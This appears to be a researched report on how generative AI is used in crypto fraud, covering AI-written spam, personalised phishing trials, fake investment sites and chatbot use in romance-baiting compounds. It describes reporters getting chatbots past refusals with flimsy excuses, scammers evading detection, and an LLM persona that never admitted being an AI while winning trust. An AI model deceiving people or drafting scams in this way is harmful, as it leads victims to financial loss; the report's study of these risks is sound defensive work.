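Some writers overstate the gap between the FBI's and Chainalysis's figures for crypto scam losses. The FBI's cryptocurrency figure for 2024 was about $9.3 billion, slightly below Chainalysis's first estimate of $9.9 billion. Thomson Reuters gave the FBI's figure as $16.6 billion, 67% above Chainalysis's estimate, but that was the FBI's total for all internet crime.

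### AI-written email

Researchers can look for AI in scammers' messages instead of relying on victims to notice it. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) did this with hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 that Barracuda, an email security company, had caught. The team came from Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago.

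Nobody can say for certain whether a person or an LLM wrote a particular email. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the researchers assumed that people had written almost all earlier emails, and they counted any that a detector flagged as AI-written as false alarms. They tested three detectors this way and also ran them on emails they had generated with LLMs, to see how much AI text the detectors missed.

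Both kinds of error affect the result. If *q* is the true share of AI-written email, *f* the share of human emails that the detector wrongly flags, and *t* the share of AI emails that it catches, it will flag a share *p* of all emails:

*p* = *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*), so *q* = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

If a detector flags 50% of emails, wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones and catches 90% of AI-written ones, the true AI-written share is (50 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or about 55%. A detector that rarely raises false alarms but misses some AI text will usually give too low a figure. The researchers used the most precise of the three detectors for their main estimate, which they described as conservative.

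Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports an estimate that LLMs had written at least 51% of spam by April 2025. The estimate was 14% for business email compromise, in which a scammer typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. The report does not give the detector's false alarm rate. That rate may have changed since 2022, because more people now polish their own writing with software, and a detector might mistake the result for an LLM's work.

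The estimates apply only to emails that Barracuda caught. If AI helps emails get past the filters, the sample underrepresents AI-written messages. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

Neither the spam share nor the business email compromise share can simply be applied to crypto fraud such as romance baiting, which combines mass first messages with long individual conversations. Spammers send huge numbers of similar messages, which an LLM can reword with little effort. Barracuda describes attackers apparently testing different versions to see which got past filters and drew more clicks. In business email compromise, a scammer who writes to one finance director has less use for many versions.

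AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human ones, but they were no more urgent. Attackers used LLMs mainly to improve their English and vary their wording, and kept the same tactics. This agrees with TRM's later view that AI has not invented new crimes.

These are the best measurements of AI use in this field because they don't depend on what victims notice. They show AI use growing from roughly nothing to half of spam in under two and a half years. But they measure the share of messages, not their number or the money they brought in, and much spam isn't fraud. A share of 51% can at most double, not grow sixfold, so any later growth will look slow.

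### What criminals tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied the people who might use these tools. They worked with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts made over more than 15 years on criminal forums and chat channels. They wanted to know which of two futures criminals were moving towards. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person can buy a packaged system that does the work of a gang. In "Vibercrime", chatbots help beginners write code, but the business of crime stays much the same.

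Hughes and colleagues found less change than either idea implies. Forum members were very interested in generative AI, but it had not made it much easier for unskilled people to enter the business. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they could already copy ready-made scripts. Skilled members used the tools for routine programming, much as they had used reference guides before. Most chose ordinary commercial products over tools built for crime, and the researchers found encouraging signs that the safeguards in those products were limiting harm.

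Fraud was one of the exceptions. The study found the most disruptive adoption of AI in running networks of fake accounts and in producing first-contact emails and "social frauds", including some romance scams. People in these businesses were already automating what they could. Hughes and colleagues argue that a major obstacle to growth in cybercrime is the boring work of administration, dealing with customers and cashing out. These findings give some independent support to TRM's labour argument, at least for the work of writing to people.

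TRM, by contrast, says crypto hackers increasingly use AI to look for vulnerabilities and deceive employees, The Block reported in August 2026. The findings may differ because TRM's index credits documented uses of AI at each stage of a crime, while the forum researchers looked for changes in what ordinary members did.

Hughes and colleagues focused on the online underground and left out organised crime groups and government hackers. That excludes many of the most important crypto scammers, since the FBI attributes crypto investment fraud largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. Managers of scam compounds don't need to discuss their software on hacking forums. The study is good evidence that AI had not transformed all cybercrime by early 2026, but weaker evidence about pig butchering.

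### Losses that nobody reports

Most victims of fraud never report it, so every count based on complaints is too low. Correcting for this is hard, and TRM's publications imply two very different corrections.

In its February article, TRM Labs wrote that in some categories, under-reporting could push estimates of harm "as much as 85% beyond observable datasets". Raising the whole $35 billion by 85% would give about $65 billion. CryptoRank, a crypto data site, quotes a March TRM report as putting annual losses above $200 billion once unreported fraud is included. That figure would fit if 85% were instead the share of losses that go unreported. The $35 billion would then be the remaining 15%, and the total would be 35 ÷ 0.15, or about $233 billion.

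The 85% probably began as a share of victims. Thomson Reuters cites academic research as finding that 85% of fraud victims never report the crime to anyone. The share of money that goes unreported can be very different. Suppose 85 people lose $500 each and don't report it, while 15 lose $20,000 each and do. Reported losses are $300,000 and the true total is $342,500, only 14% more. If shame made the people with the largest losses the least likely to report, the correction could instead be larger than 6.7-fold.

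Dividing TRM's whole $35 billion by 0.15 in this way also counts some losses twice, because most of that total comes from traced payments, which already include money from victims who told nobody. TRM does miss scams whose addresses it hasn't found, but their number can't be worked out from the share of victims who complain. The $233 billion isn't a credible estimate. The $65 billion figure takes a percentage that TRM gave only as an upper limit for some scams and applies it to all of them.

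The Consumer Federation of America applied a similar correction to the FBI's data, where it makes more sense. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the federation estimated Americans' true losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the reported amount. Its estimates of $80.7 billion for crypto losses and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's figures, so it seems to have used one multiplier for everything. The $6.3 billion is therefore an adjustment of the $893 million in complaints that mentioned AI, rather than a new measurement of AI-enabled fraud. It corrects for victims who didn't complain, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

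Estimates of unreported crime have to rely on surveys, and surveys of cybercrime have a poor record. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, then researchers at Microsoft, explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). A few people suffer most of the losses, so even a representative sample of the population may give a poor estimate of total losses. Surveyors also usually can't verify the answers, and exaggerations don't cancel out because nobody can report a negative loss.

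In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each answer represents 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Florêncio and Herley found signs that in many published surveys, one or two answers accounted for most of the estimated losses.

A survey that asks only whether victims reported the crime is less sensitive to any one answer, because each person counts as at most one victim, but it may still find very few victims. If a survey of 1,000 people finds 20 fraud victims and three of them reported it, the reporting rate is 15% and the multiplier is 6.7. If one more of the 20 had reported it, the rate would be 20% and the multiplier would be 5. Applied to $35 billion, the lower multiplier gives $175 billion instead of $233 billion.

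### The measurements side by side

Few of these sources count the same thing, and only some of them measure AI at all.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | "AI-enabled scam activity", unit not stated | "Past year", published February 2026 | About +500% |
| TRM Labs | Chainabuse reports of scams using generative AI | May 2024 to April 2025, against the previous 12 months | +456% |
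| TRM Labs | Dollars sent to all crypto scams | 2024 to 2025 | $38bn to $35bn (−8%) |
| Chainalysis, in Asia Times | Dollars sent to all crypto scams, first estimates | 2024 to 2025 | $9.9bn to $14bn (+41%) |
| Chainalysis, in Jakobson | Share of scam deposits going to scammers who use AI | 2024 to May 2025 | Just over 20% to 60% |
| FBI | Complaints that mention AI | 2025 | 22,364 complaints, $893m; no earlier count |
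| FBI | Complaints of crypto investment fraud | 2024 to 2025 | Complaints +48%, losses +25% |
| Barracuda | Share of spam written by LLMs | November 2022 to April 2025 | Near zero to 51% |
| Barracuda | Share of business email compromise written by LLMs | November 2022 to April 2025 | Near zero to 14% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Discussion and use of AI on criminal forums | Published March 2026 | Little disruption overall, more in social fraud; no growth rate |

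## Phishing messages and fake investment sites

Phishing means posing as a trusted party, in a message or on a website, to obtain money, passwords or access. Barracuda estimates that LLMs wrote about half of all spam by April 2025. This shows that senders find AI useful, but not that it fools more people. Several research teams have tested whether it does by sending harmless phishing emails to volunteers and employees. In the two trials that made the comparison, AI-written emails tailored to the recipient drew more clicks than generic ones. None of the teams measured financial losses, which in a crypto scam usually happen later, on a fake investment site.

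### How AI tailors the first message

A scammer can start with only a list of email addresses. Software searches the web for each address, and an LLM condenses the results into a short profile of the person's job, interests and colleagues. Stolen data can add private details. For example, a customer list leaked from an exchange shows who probably owns cryptocurrency.

The LLM then chooses a plausible sender, invents a reason for writing, and drafts the message in the recipient's language. Helen, the fictional bookkeeper, would get a question about her hiking photos, while a biology student might get an offer of paid research work.

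Many people have enough information online for a scammer to personalize a phishing message to them. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, found public information on 52% of the 7,741 employees of a German university. They used ordinary web searches and only the first five results for each address.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a similar tool (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024) and checked its profiles of their volunteers. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, covered the right person but contained little information in 8%, and described somebody else in 4%. The volunteers had already told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to find than strangers.

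Senders can also compare versions of a message. If each email contains its own link, the sender can see which version drew each click. If one version gets 30 clicks per 1,000 emails and another gets 45, the sender can use the second for the next batch. Companies have long tested advertising emails this way, and an LLM makes it easier to write more versions. TRM Labs writes that criminals can run thousands of small campaigns at once and adjust them as people respond, but it gives no response rates.

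### What stops a message

Chatbot companies train their products to refuse this kind of work, and they close the accounts of scammers they catch, but neither defence is reliable. *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (Reuters, 2025) tested six popular chatbots. Most refused openly fraudulent requests, but reporters eventually got phishing emails from all six, often by giving a flimsy excuse. A chatbot that refused a request in one session might accept it minutes later in another. Anthropic told the reporters it had banned scammers who tried to use its chatbot, Claude, for phishing, but a ban doesn't stop someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer, as Czybik and colleagues did.

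Spam filters catch messages that resemble known scams. Many email programs blocked the ordinary spam that Heiding and colleagues first wanted to use in their trial, so the team had to tone it down. Filters have less to recognise in newly written text. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through their university's commercial filter, it flagged one. But the emails came from a limited set of invented senders, and the researchers note that a filter could have used those names to spot the campaign.

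Recipients may also notice mistakes about themselves in a message. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails that OpenAI's GPT-4o had tailored to them. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of the emails when the model was given only their workplace, and in 43.0% when it was also given their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Mistakes had the opposite effect. One participant distrusted a message about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans".

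Everyone in that study knew the emails were phishing, so the percentages show how convincing people found them and can't predict real clicks.

### Trials that counted clicks

The most widely quoted result comes from a 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, offered them a $5 gift card and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups of about 25. Ordinary spam, lightly adapted for students, got clicks from 12% of its group, compared with 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

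This is weaker evidence that AI matches human experts than it seems, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to join research projects, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The groups were also small. With 25 people, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier trial with 112 participants, in which emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79%, compared with at most 44% for GPT-4's emails.

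Microsoft's 2025 report on digital threats gave a 54% click rate for AI-automated phishing. According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, Microsoft also gave a 12% rate for conventional phishing and said AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three figures match Heiding and colleagues' paper. If Microsoft took them from that paper, the 54% rate describes about 25 volunteers, although it sounds like a figure for the whole internet. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), covers the same 101 people, so it is not a replication.

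Czybik and colleagues' trial is much larger. They ran it as part of the regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig and warned employees a week before the first emails. Personalised AI emails had a click rate of 10.0%, or 10.4% counting only delivered emails. The rate was 3.7% for a generic survey invitation written by an LLM and 4.1% for a generic password message written by a person. A researcher also wrote individually to 100 employees, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2% clicked.

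Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation almost triples the click rate, while *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the institute where some of them work, puts the increase at 2.4 times. The trial's subgroups suggest a smaller effect. Everyone who got a personalised email had some information about them online, while most people who got a generic one had none. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people who had information online. Depending on the subgroup, 5.6% to 7.6% of them clicked on the LLM-written version and 3.3% to 6.1% on the human-written one. The click rate for personalised emails was only about one and a half to two times as high as the rates in these subgroups.

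Some of the remaining difference could come from the pretexts, which varied between the groups. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent fake phishing emails, written without an LLM, to 7,225 undergraduates. Emails that threatened the students' course registration got a click rate of 37.3%, nearly three times the 13.3% average across all versions.

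In the German trial, people with the most material online clicked on the AI emails least often. Their click rate was 6.3%, about half the rate in the other two subgroups. Czybik and colleagues found that the LLMs paraphrased long profiles more and lost some of the specific details. People with a large public presence may also be more careful with email in general, though the trial produced no clear evidence of that.

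The human researcher's large lead over AI is partly due to the team's use of small models that could run on a single graphics card and were well behind the best available in 2026. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has been comparing AI with human experts since 2023. According to SecurityWeek, Hoxhunt's AI was 31% less effective than the experts at first and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in alarming results, but better models have very likely narrowed the gap.

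In 2025, Reuters and Heiding tested chatbot-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers recruited through a retirement community and a computer club in California. Reporters chose the nine most persuasive of several dozen emails, and Heiding sent several to each volunteer. About 11% of the volunteers, or roughly 12 people, clicked. The test had no control group, so it shows that chatbot-written emails can fool older people but not whether they do so better than human-written ones.

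Reuters compared the 11% with a 5.8% success rate in phishing tests that clients of Proofpoint, a security company, ran on their own employees. But Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, while the 11% appears to be a share of people. If each of the 108 volunteers received three emails and 12 of them clicked once each, the rate per email would be 12 out of 324, or 3.7%.

| Trial | Type of email | Recipients | Clicked |
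|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Ordinary spam | About 25 | 12% |
| | One email by human experts | About 25 | 54% |
| | Personalised, by AI | About 25 | 54% |
| | Personalised, by AI with human corrections | About 25 | 56% |
| Reuters and Heiding, 2025 | Chatbot emails for older people | 108 | About 11% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| | Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
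| | Personalised, by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| | Personalised, by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

The rates in different trials aren't comparable, because Heiding's volunteers expected marketing and the German employees expected phishing. The German university also set its spam filter to let the test emails through, which a scammer couldn't do.

### From a click to a loss

People who click a link in a crypto investment scam lose money only if they also believe what they find there, buy cryptocurrency and send it. Some would never go that far. In the Reuters test, Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on an offer of discounts. He told the reporters, "I don't really need a discount," and could not explain why he had clicked.

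A higher click rate therefore may not bring in more money. If a scammer sends a generic email to 100,000 people, 4% click, and one in 200 of those pays, there are 20 victims. A personalised email with a 10% click rate would produce 50 victims if the same proportion paid. But if it mostly attracted curious people who then lost interest, and only one in 500 paid, it would also produce 20. None of the trials measured what proportion of the people who clicked went on to pay.

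Counting clicks also misses many people whom scammers reach. The fraud against Helen began when she replied to a friendly message, and she saw no link for weeks. New York's attorney general warned in an alert that scammers find victims for crypto investment fraud through social media, dating apps, unsolicited messages and advertisements, according to Orrick's summary, *New York attorney general warns of increasingly prevalent ‘pig butchering’ scams* (2026). The email trials provide little evidence about how often people answer such messages or about the long conversations that follow.

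### How a fake investment site works

A fake trading platform needs a name, a logo, price charts, a help desk and usually some staff. Generative AI can supply most of this quickly. TRM Labs found an investment scam site, Babit, whose staff portraits were probably AI-generated. Earlier scams typically used pictures of real people. A suspicious victim may be able to find the original of a stolen photograph through an image search, but a generated face has no original.

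TRM Labs also writes that AI-generated platforms closely mirror genuine exchanges. Scammers could copy websites long before LLMs, though, often with ready-made kits. The main advantage of AI is probably speed, because a scammer whose site gets blocked can put up another under a new name with new text and faces. Scammers use the same method in other kinds of fraud. *Cyber Monday AI Scam Explosion* (Cox, 2025) reports that New York officials warned Christmas shoppers about AI-generated online shops in November 2025.

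Scammers can make a fake platform show any balance they choose. When Helen sent her first $4,000, the public ledger recorded its arrival at the scammers' address. The site could then show her $4,000 or $5,200, because its display wasn't connected to the ledger. It could also copy live prices from a real market to make her imaginary trades look believable.

Scammers often allow a small withdrawal early on. If Helen had asked for $300 back after her first payment and received it, she would have taken this as proof that she could withdraw her money whenever she wanted. The scammers would have returned $300 of her own money before she sent them another $60,000.

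When a victim tries to withdraw a larger sum, the site demands a tax, a fee or a security deposit. The New York attorney general's alert describes the same sequence, in which scammers show fake images of profits, demand invented fees and then cut off contact. The demand is a sign of fraud, because if Helen's account really held $90,000, the platform could deduct a $9,000 charge and send her the rest. The scammers ask for new money because the account is empty. Victims may still pay, since $9,000 seems small beside the $90,000 they expect to get back.

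### MetaMax's chief executive

MetaMax, the pyramid scheme with the apparently AI-generated chief executive, told people they could earn large returns on their investments by engaging with social media content. According to TRM Labs, it had a third party create the avatar and sought victims worldwide, particularly in the Philippines.

A pyramid scheme pays its earlier members with money from later ones, so it has to keep recruiting. A chief executive gives members someone to trust and to show their friends. Organisers could hire an actor to play the part, but the public might recognise the actor, and the police could question them. An avatar avoids both problems, and organisers can keep using it in new videos for as long as the scheme lasts.

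MetaMax took in close to $200 million, which is probably more than its members lost. If 100 people each pay in $1,000 and the organisers return $30,000 to the earliest members, the scheme has received $100,000, but its members have lost $70,000. TRM gives no figure for what MetaMax paid back. Members recruiting friends and relatives may have contributed much more to its growth than the avatar did.

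### Fake jobs

Fake-job scams often combine an offer like MetaMax's with the fake balance shown on a fraudulent trading site. A fake recruiter offers easy online work, such as liking videos or rating products, and the victim watches their earnings grow on a dashboard. The first small payment may be real. Then the victim has to deposit increasing amounts of cryptocurrency to unlock more tasks or withdraw their wages. This can work on people who would never invest with a stranger, because they believe they are paying to collect money they have earned.

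TRM Labs lists fake jobs among the scams that criminals run with AI, but does not estimate how many fake job scams use it. An LLM is well suited to writing the recruiter's messages, especially in several languages. The scam's dashboard needs no AI once it is running, since it only displays invented numbers.

Hackers also use fake job offers to steal from crypto companies. They send an employee an offer that contains malicious software, then use the software to reach the company's funds. The employee doesn't have to pay anything, and the main loss falls on the employer or its customers.

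### AI as the bait

As TRM describes it, MetaMax was AI-enabled but not AI-themed, because it used an AI-generated face to sell something other than AI. A scam that sells a nonexistent AI trading bot through a hand-written website is AI-themed without using AI.

Claiming to use AI helps scammers because it seems to explain returns that would otherwise look absurd. A bot that earned 1% a day would turn $1,000 into almost $38,000 within a year if the owner reinvested the profits. Most people would doubt a human trader who promised this, but they may be less sure what software can do, and they don't expect to understand how it works.

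According to TRM Labs, 17% of crypto scams with working websites use AI products as bait. TRM calls the rapid rise to this share notable but gives no earlier percentage for comparison.

The 17% is a share of scams, not money, so a site that has fooled nobody counts as much as one that has taken millions. The figure leaves out scams without a website, and if TRM counts each copy of a site separately, one gang with many copies could raise it considerably.

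The 17% also doesn't show how many scams use AI. It would include the handwritten site with the nonexistent bot, but exclude a romance-baiting scam in which a chatbot directs victims to an ordinary fake exchange. The share of scams that use AI could be far higher, especially now that LLMs make it easy to write any website.

In August 2026 New York officials warned that AI-generated voices, videos and advertisements, along with fake cryptocurrency projects and platforms, were making investment fraud more convincing. Whale Alert's *New York warns that AI-generated crypto scams helped push investment fraud losses* (2026) links these scams in its headline to losses of more than $8 billion in 2025. That figure matches the FBI's total for all investment fraud, of which complaints that mentioned AI made up less than 8%.

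## Chatbots in romance-baiting scams

A romance-baiting scam takes weeks of conversation, while a phishing email needs only one click. LLMs now do much of the writing that workers in scam compounds used to do by hand, and some operations use a chatbot to make the first contact. But most of the evidence describes workers who paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT and paste its answers back. This is assistance rather than full automation, in which software would hold the whole conversation without anyone choosing or sending the replies.

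### The work before LLMs

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025 with 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting scams and with five victims. Of the workers, 115 had held low-level jobs, and most of these were survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

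One worker described a company of about 100 people in teams of 12. Recruits finished a training course and then joined the "customer attracting" team, which sent scripted messages. Team leaders answered their questions and reported disobedient workers to a "punishment team". Companies also kept workers in debt by charging inflated prices for basic amenities, and one billed a worker for "breathing seaside air".

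Workers started by messaging strangers in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number. In the first few conversations they had to find out the person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept raising doubts, because the next stage took a lot of labour.

The next stage was weeks or months of daily chat. A survivor from Myawaddy, in Myanmar, posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in beauty. Managers had chosen that industry because most men wouldn't ask much about it. Workers copied and pasted from scripts, and trainers taught them how to comfort and flatter a "client".

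Once the victim trusted the persona, the worker handed the account to senior staff, who introduced the fake investment. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers. In the example of Helen, the invented bookkeeper, the person who wrote as Daniel for seven weeks would probably have handed her to someone else before she was shown the trading site, but she would have seen the same name and photograph throughout.

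In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building, and the rest handled the investment stage, management, money laundering and technology. In their abstract, Gressel and colleagues present the 87% as a share of scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this one division.

Leaks from other compounds are consistent with this account. WBUR's *How a whistleblower risked his life to reveal the inner workings* (2026) describes a man who was forced to work in a compound in Laos and secretly contacted Andy Greenberg, a senior writer at Wired. According to Pixel Envy's *Secrets of a Scam Compound*, a commentary on Greenberg's reporting, the man shared managers' internal chats, video recordings and training guides. His bosses had taught him to create fake profiles and given him scripts to follow.

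McPherson and Kelly (2026), in *Scammers’ abandoned Cambodia compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud*, described papers that scammers left in O'Smach, near the Thai border. The papers included a profile of a 73-year-old Japanese retiree with his phone number and bank balance. Some rooms in the compound imitated police offices in Singapore and Australia. Free Malaysia Today's *Abandoned Cambodian scam hub exposes brutality, banality of fraud* (2026) reports that other documents showed the managers leased space to separate scam groups. The Cambodian government said the site was a hotel. If several groups share a compound, one may use AI heavily while another still works from paper.

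### What ChatGPT does in the compounds

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI. All said their operations used ChatGPT every day, and 30 said workers reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The interviewees may not be typical, because the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, but ChatGPT must be common if all 34 reported its use.

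Workers routinely used ChatGPT to translate messages, rewrite rough drafts in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional, and write replies based on the chat history they pasted in. A worker playing Daniel could paste in a month of Helen's messages and get a reply that mentioned her late husband by name, even if the worker did not remember him or know English. One insider told the researchers, "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English".

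Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described more advanced uses. Some operations used LLMs to vary their opening messages, and some managers handed out prompts that had worked well. In a few trials, one worker used an LLM to answer several victims at once. Another insider said that bots sent the greetings and "real people took over when they replied".

The researchers heard of no operation in which an LLM ran the whole trust-building stage. The insiders stressed that senior specialists handled the investment stage. That stage is short, and one mistake can waste weeks of work.

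OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, apparently based in Cambodia, that the company banned. The scammers posed as young women and commented on social media posts, often about golf, by men who seemed to be over 40 and often worked in medicine. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English, but sometimes they asked it for a reply in the voice of a flirtatious young woman and supplied her name, job and hobbies.

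The scammers wrote fluently but didn't reliably succeed. Some of their posts got no response, and some targets recognised the scam or told them to go away. Payments of thousands of dollars came up in other conversations, though OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had made them.

### A dating agency with a chatbot at the door

OpenAI's most automated romance case, which it calls "Date Bait", is described in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The operation, very likely in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men with expensive tastes. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

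On Telegram, automated replies and workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation. The receptionist then handed the man to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to pay for a series of "tasks". Staff also had ChatGPT write daily reports on each victim, including how much the scammers hoped to take in a last payment they called the "kill".

This scheme combined a romance scam with a fake-job scam, and victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. The chatbot's task was also easier than Daniel's, because the men had already clicked on an advertisement for a dating service and it only had to keep them interested long enough to pass them on. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded.

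The cases and the interviews suggest this division of labour:

| Task | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Writes greetings; sometimes runs the opening chat | Choose the audience and take over promising targets |
| Translation | Translates in both directions | Paste messages in and out |
| Daily chat | Drafts replies from the chat history | Choose, edit and send them |
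| Keeping track of victims | Writes summaries and status reports | Decide whom to pursue and for how much |
| Video calls | Alters a face | Appear on camera |
| Taking the money | Drafts and translates messages | Senior staff lead the conversation |

### Could an LLM build the trust alone?

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment in which 22 people each chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, one a person and the other an LLM. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and did not mention AI. They asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, using only text.

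The human partners came from the lead researcher's university, received six hours of training, and chatted as part of their regular work. Both kinds of partner followed a week-long plan drawn from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversation platonic.

Participants would have recognised an ordinary chatbot because it answers instantly and never writes first. The team therefore built software around two models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly summarised them. Each morning the software prepared new instructions containing the persona's life story, the plan for the day, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages, so that the LLM could keep track of the relationship. The software also delayed replies, split up long ones and added small typing errors. If the chat went quiet, an LLM judged whether the participant might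 welcome another message.

The plan became more personal over the week. On the fourth day, the LLM's persona claimed to have a fever, which invited sympathy. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake trading platform.

About 46% of participants (roughly ten people) installed the LLM's app, and 18% (roughly four) installed the human's. Participants also trusted the LLM more. If they had trusted both partners equally, a gap in the combined trust score at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The LLM did best on emotional trust and feelings of connection. Its leads on reliability and on trust in online communication were too small to rule out chance.

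Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM. One participant called it "a very good listener", and another described the chats as "almost addictive". When the LLM forgot a name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful, and participants accepted this.

The difference in app installations is less certain than it looks from the percentages. If ten people installed the LLM's app and four installed the human's, an exact test for paired answers gives a p-value below 0.05 only if all four also installed the LLM's app. If one of them did not, the p-value rises to 0.07. The partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, the human a puzzle game and the LLM a productivity tool, so some participants may simply have preferred the tool.

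The human partners had six hours of training, while workers in scam compounds practise for months under threat of punishment. The researchers acknowledge that their human partners' results probably understate what real scammers can achieve. Part of the LLM's advantage may also have come from its availability, since it could reply within minutes for most of the day.

Installing a free app is also different from sending $60,000 to a stranger. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had good reason to think the app was safe. They had also agreed to chat every day, whereas most people who get a message from a stranger can ignore it. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out. Gressel and colleagues note that a week is short compared with a real scam, and that the test cannot predict financial losses.

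Some features of the study may have made deception harder than in real life. The participants came largely from a university community and were probably more familiar with technology than many victims. They could also compare the LLM with a human partner. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because nearly all the participants who had briefly suspected the LLM had decided it was human. But the comparison may also have helped, and Helen had no second partner to compare with Daniel.

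The experiment is good evidence that an LLM can keep up a friendly relationship by text for a week, but weak evidence that it can do so better than an experienced scammer. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so current ones would probably do at least as well.

### Why safety filters miss it

The researchers then checked whether commercial safeguards would have stopped their LLM. They gave its instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked each model five questions 20 times each, including whether it was a bot. None of the 300 responses disclosed that the model was an AI.

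The researchers also tested three tools that developers use to screen text for harmful content. Sending real victims' chats to outside companies would have been unethical, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, and experts reviewed a sample. They counted a conversation as flagged if a tool objected to any message in it.

| Tool | Tax scams flagged | Online shopping scams flagged | Romance baiting flagged |
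|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Google's Perspective | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

Gressel and colleagues examined the flagged romance conversations counted in the 18.8% and judged every flag to be false, so the paper gives the detection rate as zero. In one conversation, OpenAI's tool had mistaken affectionate teasing for harassment.

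OpenAI's and Google's tools mainly look for abusive language and missed the other scams too, so only Llama Guard's result shows that romance baiting is unusually hard to catch. The conversations also stopped before the investment stage. A filter that flagged them would have to flag kindness from a stranger, and would probably flag many real couples too. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across a whole conversation, such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of investments. But if the scammer moves to another tool before mentioning money, the AI company may never see that pattern.

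### How AI companies catch scammers

AI companies have had more success investigating accounts than filtering single messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet, that the company found through a tip from WhatsApp. Its members used dating personas to sell fake cryptocurrency and gold investments, ran gambling scams, and posed as police. In the Date Bait case, some users stated their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

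OpenAI banned both networks, but its *Scam operations* (2025) says scam centres very often try to start again after a ban and change their behaviour to avoid detection. Some told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. When WhatsApp shut down one operation's fake investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them.

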